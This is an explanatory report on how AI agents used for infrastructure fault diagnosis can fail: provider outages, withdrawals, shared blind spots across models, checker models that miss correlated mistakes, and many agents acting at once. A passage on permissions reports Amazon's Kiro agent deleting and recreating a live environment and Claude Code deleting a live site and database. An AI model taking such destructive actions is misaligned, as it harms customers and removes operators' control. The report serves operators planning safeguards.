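On the morning of September 3, 2026, three large providers had outages at once. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) said that outages were common but that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. Grok is the model of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's stated cause |
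|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a fix in place for ChatGPT by 15:17, although its status page later recorded another period of errors. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least half an hour, and perhaps for an hour and a half.

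Some people also had problems with Google's Gemini. Independent monitoring showed about half an hour of failures, but Google's public record lists no Gemini incident that day.

The outages also affected products that depended on these models. Cursor, a coding tool, had errors and failed agent tasks for more than two hours. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) attributes these problems to the fault at Anthropic. Cursor opened an incident 54 minutes after Claude's errors began. Duke University's computing department handled the OpenAI and Anthropic outages as its own service incidents, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026).

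Only some Claude models failed. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, including what Anthropic called an exhaustive list of affected models. The list covers versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus, but none of the smaller Sonnet or Haiku models. By 15:25 only two versions of Opus were still affected. An agent that could switch to a smaller Claude model might have kept working without changing providers.

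The Claude and Grok outages were plausibly connected. They began within seven minutes of each other, which would be unlikely if the faults were unrelated. Anthropic is also one of SpaceXAI's largest customers. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines. It didn't name them or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis, though Musk promised "corrective action", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

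Anthropic did not confirm the connection. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the causes were different, or that Anthropic, which also rents machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, moved its work to other data centres while Memphis was still down.

OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the other two. It started more than an hour after them, and the company blamed routing. ITPro mentions a theory that people who lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A surge in traffic can expose a routing fault, but nobody has shown that this happened. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no outages that morning, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally. In the reports that followed, no company linked the three failures.

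The companies' downtime figures allow a rough estimate of how often their outages would overlap by chance. If Claude's 13 hours of downtime in 90 days came in three-hour outages, ChatGPT's 8 hours came in two-hour outages, and all of them started at random times, a Claude outage would overlap with a ChatGPT outage about once every six years. But engineers make most of their changes during working hours, when demand is also highest. If every outage fell within the busiest quarter of the week, they would overlap about once every year and a half. OpenAI's part in the events of September 3 could therefore easily have been a coincidence.

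### Worse answers without an outage

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a model's answers can get worse while the service stays available. In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. The faults were in the systems that ran the model, and the model itself had not changed.

One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Another fault occasionally made the model choose a very unlikely next word, so an answer in English might include Thai or Chinese characters. The last came from a compiler bug that sometimes made the system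 discard the most likely next word.

The misrouting went on for a month before Anthropic began correcting it on September 4. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations with bad answers. The complaints were also confusing because some customers got one bad answer after another while others got none. Once a request went to a wrong server, that customer's later requests were likely to go there too. The faults also varied with the hardware, so the quality of the same model could differ between customers. Those who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud had fewer misrouted requests than those who used Anthropic directly.

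Software can detect an outage within seconds from the error message, but a poor diagnosis is harder to detect because it arrives in the same format as a good one. If an agent restarts a web service when it should have repaired the database behind it, the restart may work for a few hours. The operator then sees a resolved incident, followed by what looks like a new one.

Small declines are also hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose an agent normally diagnoses 90% of faults correctly and falls to 85%. An operator would need to check about 250 diagnoses to have a four in five chance of detecting the decline, with a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. A water company with 20 faults a month would need about a year to collect that many. A provider serving a thousand such companies could do so in about nine hours, which is an advantage of a large shared supplier. But the provider would need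 to know whether each repair worked, and operators may not want to share that information.

An operator can shorten the wait by keeping a few hundred past faults whose causes it knows and running the agent on them every night. This would catch a general decline but could easily miss one that affects 0.8% of requests, since only about two faults in a set of 250 would be affected.

Providers often let API customers choose a fixed version of a model, which prevents unexpected upgrades. Fixing the version would not have prevented the faults of 2025, because the version stayed the same throughout. Operators who buy a finished agent may not be able to do this. AWS doesn't name the model in its DevOps Agent, so a customer might not know that the model had changed.

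### When the model is no longer available

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. A June executive order had called for a voluntary system for giving the government access to new models, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

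The models were unavailable for 19 days, or about 456 hours. Ordinary outages, at 13 hours every 90 days, would take almost nine years to add up to that. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the order covered only two models, and an older one may be adequate for an agent that mostly restarts web services. Customers who had adopted the newest models to diagnose faults that older ones couldn't faced a greater risk.

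Such a customer could go back to an older Claude model, move to another provider or return the work to its engineers. The choice was harder because no one could be sure how long the withdrawal would last. Moving an agent properly can take weeks of testing, which is wasted if the withdrawn model comes back the next day, but waiting only delays the move if the model never returns.

Running the service from many data centres does not protect against an order like this, and a second American provider is a weaker backup against it than against a broken router. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. An operator in Europe or India could lose both providers through a decision in Washington, even if the two share no equipment.

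A provider can also lose the machines it runs on. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic would have to replace the capacity in that time or serve its customers with less. SpaceX sells a competing model, so it could end the agreement for reasons unrelated to the quality of the service.

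Ordinary retirement is less disruptive but much more common. Providers retire old models to free chips for newer ones. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is short notice for a grid company that tests new software for months and expects its equipment to last for decades. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian runs on Gemini 2.0, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. Like every agent built on a hosted model, RAN Guardian will eventually need its model replaced.

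A retirement date also makes customers switch models at about the same time. If forty operators have the same 60 days to move to the same new model, any fault that the model misdiagnoses becomes a risk in all forty networks by the deadline. Operators who move early may find the problem first, but that helps the others only if they share what they found. Longer notice and staggered deadlines would reduce this risk more than another backup server would.

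### Switching to another provider

The usual advice after an outage is to have a second provider ready. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst quoted by ITPro, recommends using several models and planning how to work without them. But two providers can be down at the same time, as ChatGPT and Claude were on the morning of September 3. If two services had the downtime reported for ChatGPT and Claude and failed independently, both would be unavailable for only about 11 minutes a year. That morning, ChatGPT and Claude were down together for at least three times as long.

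Shared suppliers are one reason the theoretical figure is too low. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) gives an example from June 2025. Google Cloud copied a policy with blank fields to its systems around the world within seconds, which triggered a software defect, and many of Google's services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, because Cloudflare kept some of their data with an outside company that failed along with Google. A customer that bought from both Google and Cloudflare, partly as a precaution, could have lost service from both.

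Model providers have similar dependencies, as the rental of Colossus and OpenAI's July 23 outage show. Choosing a different model inside one product gives even less protection. For instance, changing the model in Azure SRE Agent's settings doesn't help if the agent itself fails. Tauschek advises operators to list every company between themselves and each model, including clouds, network providers and the services that check passwords.

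The second provider must also have enough capacity for the first one's customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that rivals including Claude and Gemini saw more activity during one ChatGPT outage. Claude has also failed under what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that many people were then leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to deploy its models on US defence networks. This suggests that a rival's customers can arrive faster than a provider can add capacity, although in this case they were leaving because of a boycott rather than an outage.

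Suppose two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other faces 140% of the load it can handle, and almost three requests in ten fail. If software automatically retries each failed request up to three times, the surviving provider receives about 3.7 times as many requests as it can handle, without being able to serve any more of them. To absorb a complete failure, each provider would have to use no more than half its capacity, much as the N-1 rule requires of power lines, which would leave many expensive chips idle.

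Infrastructure operators probably account for a small part of all AI traffic, so a provider could serve them first with little effect on other customers. Operators could arrange this in advance by contract. OpenAI already sells a faster service called Priority Processing, but customers using it also had slow responses in the June 2 outage because the fault delayed requests before they reached the model.

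Switching to a backup model can go wrong even when the backup works. Engineers adjust an agent's instructions to suit one model and write software that expects commands in a certain format. A different model may interpret "isolate the server" as an order to shut it down, or leave out a detail that the software needs. An operator that first tries its backup during an outage may discover these problems only when it needs the backup to work. Tauschek recommends testing the backup on real instructions and real commands, checking its speed, cost, safety rules and data location, and keeping its accounts and contracts active.

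A provider failure can also interrupt an agent partway through a repair. The model may stop responding after the agent has moved traffic away from a faulty machine but before it has restarted the machine. The replacement needs a record of the completed steps, so the operator must keep that record outside the failed provider's systems. It also helps if steps are safe to repeat. Sending "Set the pump to 40%" twice has the same result as sending it once, whereas sending "Raise the pump by 10%" twice raises the pump's setting twice.

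Automatic failover works best when a model stops answering. It responds to errors and delays, so it would not have caught most of Claude's poor answers in 2025. Before switching by hand, someone has to notice the decline and have reason to think the other model isn't making the same mistakes.

### A smaller model on site

Some developers publish their models' files, so an operator can download a model and run it on its own computers. An outage at a provider cannot stop that copy, and nobody outside the operator can change or retire it. A government could still ban its use, but the ban would not immediately remove the copy from the operator's computers.

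The drawback is that a model small enough to run on an operator's own machines will usually be less capable than the best hosted ones. It can be a good backup for an afternoon but not for a month, because the extra mistakes add up. Suppose an operator has 1,000 alarms a year, and a hosted model diagnoses 90% of them correctly and a small one 60%. If the hosted model is unavailable 0.6% of the time, the small model handles about six alarms a year and makes about two more mistakes than the hosted one would have made. During a 19-day withdrawal, it would handle about 52 alarms and make about 16 more mistakes.

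The operator can also give the small model less to do. Tauschek suggests deciding in advance which tasks can wait, which can go to a smaller model and which must return to people. A small model could sort alarms and find the right page of a manual while engineers choose the repair. This would be slower than usual, but engineers would make the decisions most likely to cause harm if wrong.

Running a model on site also takes equipment, and staff to install security updates and test the model when the network changes. A large grid company can do this, but a water company that bought an agent because it had nobody on duty overnight probably can't. Utilities in a region could share one installation, though they would then depend on that installation instead.

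A backup that nobody uses also tends to stop working without anyone noticing. Passwords expire, and the network changes until the model's instructions no longer describe it accurately. Sending the backup model one routine alarm in twenty would expose such problems early. Many operators would probably download the same popular model, so although they would no longer go offline together, they could still misdiagnose the same fault.

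## Whether different models share the same blind spots

A backup model keeps an agent working when the main provider is down. It also protects the operator from bad diagnoses, but only if the two models make different mistakes. Switching models or asking both doesn't help with a shared blind spot, which is a kind of case that several models all get wrong. Engineers had already worried about shared mistakes in ordinary software, and the best-known test for them dates from 1986.

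### Twenty-seven programs and a million cases

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same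 million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If each program had failed at the same rate but independently of the others, there would have been only about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

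Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programs overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods rather than unclear instructions. Some parts of the problem were harder than others for everyone.

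The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Of those, 27 never failed on a million cases. The others had 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected by chance.

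Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of that 387 average, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote one like that. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. When two of the three programs had made it, they outvoted the correct one, and the worst groups still failed on 419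 cases.

A broader study found a similarly modest gain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the corresponding figure was 24%.

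In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the instructions made almost no difference. If this holds for agents, forty operators that write their own prompts for the same model gain little variety. No mixture of models beat the best single one either. The strongest pair reached 97%, but one of its members reached 98% alone. An operator with one clearly superior model could therefore make its diagnoses worse by letting weaker models vote. The researchers left out the largest models, partly because of cost, so the figures may differ for the models that operators would choose today.

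### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Two models that give the same wrong diagnosis appear to confirm each other, whereas different wrong diagnoses would at least warn an engineer that something is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues used two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%. A third test, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, also showed strongly correlated errors.

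Random picking is a low standard, though, because exam writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, and people who get a question wrong probably also choose the same ones. The comparison shows that the models' errors are far from independent, but not that they are more alike than human experts' errors.

Buying models from different companies reduced shared errors less than a customer might hope. Two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller one. Two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average also shared wrong answers more often than two of average accuracy, by 5 points in the larger group and about 14 in the smaller one.

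Some similarities between models can't be guessed from their brand names. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. An operator that used one to back up the other would have had almost no protection against a wrong answer.

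It is less clear whether better models make the problem worse. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two results can both be true because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests. Two excellent models might rarely be wrong together, yet give the same wrong answer when they are.

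*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure, but it deserves little weight. Spiro asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for all three models, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have errors with a correlation of almost 1 by this measure.

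### The all-wrong rate

The all-wrong rate (β) is the fraction of cases on which every model in a group is wrong, which figures for pairs of models don't show. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for as many as 67 models from 21 providers.

The rate at which every model is wrong on the same question, β, limits what an operator can gain by combining models. A vote chooses one of the models' answers, and so does a router, software that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. If every answer is wrong, neither can choose a right one, so their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads the models' answers and then writes a new one, since it might find something they all missed.

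Two groups of models can have the same pairwise error correlations but differ greatly in how often all their models are wrong at once. Suppose each group has three models and diagnoses the same 100 faults. In both groups, each model is wrong on 20 faults and any two models are both wrong on 10, so all the pairwise correlations are equal.

| Number of faults | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 70 | 60 |
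| Exactly one model wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two models wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three models wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Highest possible accuracy, 1 − β | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 70% | 90% |

Group A has no blind spot shared by all its models, so a perfect router could get every fault right. But a majority vote would be right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for any single model, assuming that the two wrong models give the same answer. In group B, a majority vote does as well as a perfect router, but both miss the 10 faults that every model gets wrong. An operator who knew only the pairwise figures couldn't tell which group it had bought.

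Chen's results vary a great deal with the kind of question:

| Test | Cases every model got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

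The mathematics test used all 67 models, the programming test 18 and the multiple-choice science test 52. All four results are based on very few events, so their intervals are wide. The programming figure would have been a fifth lower if one model had solved one more problem.

In mathematics, the best model was wrong on about 54 of the 330 problems, and on 17 of those the other 66 models were all wrong too. That is nearly a third of its mistakes, or a common-cause share of roughly 0.3. This is three times the value in the earlier beta-factor example, although it comes from exam problems, not network faults.

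Chen fitted a standard statistical model to how often pairs of AI models failed together. It predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on about 2.1% of the problems, but the true figure was about two and a half times as high. The prediction was accurate for two models, and the gap widened as Chen added more.

A small set of problems that are too hard for every model would explain the pattern, because it acts like the shared cause in the beta-factor model. If 5% of problems are too hard for every model, and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest, three models will all fail on 5.8% of problems and ten models will all fail on 5.0%.

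### Flawed questions and multiple choice

When every model misses the same test question, the question or its answer key may be at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model missed. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of those seven questions had a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option.

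Bradley adds that such questions are unusual, but Chen's mathematics test had only 17 events, so a few could change the result. If five of the 17 had faulty answers, the all-wrong rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. Automatic grading can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Chen's first grading program underrated one model by 26 percentage points, so Chen regraded all the answers.

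The science results depended heavily on the form of the question. Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the multiple-choice test and asked the models to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions that every model missed rose from zero to ten.

Guessing explains at least part of the difference. Each question had four options, so if 52 models knew nothing and guessed independently, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. At least one model in a group that large will nearly always give the right answer, but the operator still has to recognise it. On the multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, while the best single model was right 85% of the time. In another test, with 15 models, Chen's routers captured little or none of the possible gain.

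Fault diagnosis is usually closer to free response than to multiple choice, since an alarm doesn't come with a list of possible causes. An agent with a fixed list of permitted repairs faces something like multiple choice, but the right repair may not be on the list, as was the case when Takayama deleted a firewall rule to test AWS's agent.

The free-response figure may also be unreliable, because a panel of five language models graded those answers. The graders mostly agreed, but they could have made the same mistakes.

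### Why models share mistakes

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no shared training data in the modern sense, yet they made the same errors. Any group of problem solvers, human or AI, is therefore likely to share some errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives several reasons why AI models may share more.

Developers train large models on much of the same public text and code, so a mistake that is common there can end up in all of them. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Models can also share gaps where the data has little coverage, such as on a relay fault that few engineers have written about publicly.

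Some models are also built from others. A company can train a published model further, or train a new model on an older one's answers, which is called distillation. The new model can then make the same mistakes as the old one, even if another company sells it under another name. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two models with the same basic architecture shared wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, a slightly larger effect than having the same developer.

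Developers also use similar methods. They reward models for answers that people prefer and compare them on many of the same public tests. A weakness that none of those tests measures can remain in every company's model, because no developer has a strong reason to fix it.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, though the answer would affect what an operator should buy. If inheritance is the main cause, a model with a different ancestry would solve much of the problem. If the main cause is a gap in public data, every general-purpose model will have the same gap, and the operator would do better to add its own maintenance records, which may include the missing faults.

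Asking the same model again is no substitute for asking a different one. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, after removing the passages that contained the answers. On three of the questions, it gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so the randomness in how the model chooses words made almost no difference to those answers.

### One model checking another

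A common safeguard is to have a second model review what the first proposes. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version, in which one model graded the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company. The graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever they had got the question wrong. A checker weaker than the model it reviews may therefore block good repairs as well as approve bad ones.

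A second model can still be worth having. Suppose an agent and a checker each misdiagnose 20 faults in 100, and both are wrong on 10 of them, like any pair in the table of groups A and B. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same diagnosis 60% of the time, as in the smaller group that Kim and colleagues studied. The two will then agree on 76 faults, and an engineer will have to settle the other 24. Six of the 76 agreed diagnoses, or about 8%, will be wrong, compared with 20% of the agent's diagnoses without the checker.

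But if the operator assumed that the mistakes were independent, and that wrong diagnoses were random choices among three possibilities, it would expect only 2% of the agreed diagnoses to be wrong, when the true rate is four times as high. The danger is that the operator uses the lower figure to justify letting the agent act alone.

A checker's average miss rate can also understate how many of an agent's mistakes get through. Suppose an agent deals with 900 ordinary faults and 100 unusual ones, and proposes 40 bad repairs for the ordinary faults and 60 for the unusual ones. The checker misses 10% of bad repairs for ordinary faults but 80% for unusual ones. If someone tested it on bad repairs spread evenly over all 1,000 faults, it would miss 17%, so the operator might expect 17 of the agent's 100 bad repairs to get through. But 52 would, because most of the agent's bad repairs are for unusual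 faults, where the checker also does worse.

Ghanem writes this as a formula. If b is the chance that the agent makes a mistake on a given case and t the chance that the checker misses it, then the fraction of cases in which a mistake gets through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the first term is 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017 and the covariance is 0.035, so the overlap adds about twice as much to the rate of missed mistakes as the models' separate weaknesses do. Ghanem proposes that operators measure the overlap by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes inserted by someone else. The ratio here is 52% to 17%, or about 3, compared with 1 for independent models.

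The formula applies old mathematics to a new case, and Ghanem reports no experiment with it, but it suggests which checks are worth adding. A program that calculates how electricity will flow through the grid can test whether opening a breaker would overload a line. The program uses the laws of physics and was not trained on the text that misled the agent. It has different limits. It can show that a repair is safe for the grid but not that the diagnosis was right, and its map of the grid may be out of date.

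Engineers are another source of independent judgment, but a less independent one if they read the agent's explanation first. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the model's output. That would take longer than approving a restart with a button, so an operator would probably reserve it for repairs that are hard to undo.

### Tests on cloud faults

Most of these experiments used exam questions or short programs, and none involved a power grid or a telephone network. Tests of agents on faults in cloud software are more like an operator's work.

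*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 faults created in two practice systems, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. An agent starts with a complaint, such as a failed payment, and has to find the faulty component and the type of fault. It can use 12 tools to read logs, settings, alerts and source code. Wang and colleagues recorded the tools' outputs in advance, so every model could examine the same evidence.

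The best of the eleven models tested scored 78% on the shop and 68% on the ticket system. The hardest faults in the ticket system were slowdowns, such as an overloaded processor or a delayed network connection, in which every service could appear healthy. Six models from five companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero on these slowdowns. GPT-5 diagnosed almost 90% of the system's other faults.

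Six of the eleven models scored zero, so they all missed the same faults. The other five scored 29%, 22%, 11%, 6% and 2%. Even if no two of them solved the same fault, together they solved at most 70%, so at least 30% of the faults were missed by all eleven models. The best model solved 29%, so this all-wrong rate can't be above 71%. Even 30% is far higher than any all-wrong rate in Chen's tests, but it applies to one difficult category with at most 76 faults.

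The models may not be the only cause of the shared blind spots. All of them used the same tools, and the alerts showed only that some measurement had crossed a limit. If a company's monitoring doesn't record the evidence needed to diagnose a fault, a different model won't have it either. The agent software matters as well. With the same model, one program for running the agent diagnosed 67% of all faults in the ticket system and another diagnosed 55%. Newer models have replaced several of those tested and would probably do better, but their remaining mistakes might still overlap.

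The wrong diagnoses suggest how different models could make the same mistake. Agents sometimes blamed the component that produced the most alarming messages. When a shared database failed, some blamed the services that reported errors, not the database. These are natural mistakes for any system that has learned to associate a symptom with its usual cause.

Even correct answers often rested on that kind of association. In about a third of its cases on the shop, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such diagnoses from three models, and in 73 the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing its source. This shortcut works for common faults but will fail when an unusual fault produces the same message, and a second model that takes the same shortcut won't catch the error.

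*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found something similar in reports of cloud incidents. Engineers often describe a fault as "A due to B", and the models tended to repeat A, the visible problem, while missing B, the cause. In one case, users couldn't upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model identified the upload problem but attributed it to a "backend service, API, or database". The automatic scoring still rated this answer highly because so much of the description matched, and a checker that looks for similar wording could make the same error.

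An operator can measure how often models share blind spots on its own faults by running several models on faults it has already solved and counting those that every model misses. If there are none among 300, the rate at which all the models miss such faults is probably below 1%. A water company with 20 faults a month would need 15 months to collect 300, so small operators would have to pool their records. Most of those records would describe common faults, which the models are least likely to miss, so the company would also need to add rare faults from old incident reports or simulations.

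## Many agents taking the same action at once

Agents can also do harm together even when none of them has made a mistake, for example if many of them move traffic to the same backup route in the same minute. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

There seems to be no public record of AI agents causing this kind of failure in critical infrastructure, so the evidence comes from older automatic equipment and experiments. How much harm many agents could do together also depends on how much each one is allowed to change, and the best-known incident illustrating this involved a single agent.

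### One agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending, for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without needing a second person's approval, as AWS would normally require.

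Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon's reply did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. They differ on the remedy. If the only problem was a badly configured role, AWS can correct the role and apply the same limits to people and software. If the agent chose deletion as a repair, it needs narrower permissions than the engineer who uses it, because most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix a fault, whereas an agent may do it within seconds.

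Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whichever account of it is correct, so they are the safer lesson to draw. Microsoft, for example, bans delete commands in Azure SRE Agent. After the incident, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

Other tools have caused similar damage. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an engineer who was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. His new laptop had a small setup mistake, and the agent deleted the live site and its database. He recovered the data with help from AWS, and later wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent make the changes from start to finish.

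### The 50.2 hertz rule

Germany's solar panels show that many small actions, each correct on its own, can together cause a disaster. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less.

Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators on local grids to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was reasonable for a single solar roof, since a high frequency means the grid has too much power. Solar supplied very little of Germany's electricity at the time, so there was little reason to worry about all the roofs switching off at once.

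By 2012, Germany had about 25,000 megawatts of solar capacity. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), from the association of European grid operators, found that about 14,000 megawatts would disconnect at 50.2 hertz. The likely loss was smaller, because panels don't all produce at full power at the same time. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry, cites a study that estimated it at about 9,000 megawatts in sunny weather. The connected European grid had reserves to cover a sudden loss of up to 3,000 megawatts. By disconnecting together, the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, would therefore have turned a modest surplus of power into a severe shortage.

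The European grid's frequency rarely reaches 50.2 hertz, and ENTSO-E found no severe risk in normal operation. But the frequency passed that level in 2003 and 2006, when parts of the grid separated from each other. In 2006, wind farms disconnected and reconnected uncontrollably at around 50.2 hertz, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that the same event would have caused a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012.

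The remedy was to stop the inverters from all switching off at the same frequency. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German forum on grid technology, recommended that inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Inverters that couldn't do this would get different cut-off frequencies according to their type.

Suppose the 9,000 megawatts switch off in nine equal steps as the frequency rises, and the grid has a surplus of 2,500 megawatts. The first three steps remove 3,000 megawatts, the frequency stops rising, and the other 6,000 stay connected. With a single cut-off frequency, all 9,000 megawatts would disconnect.

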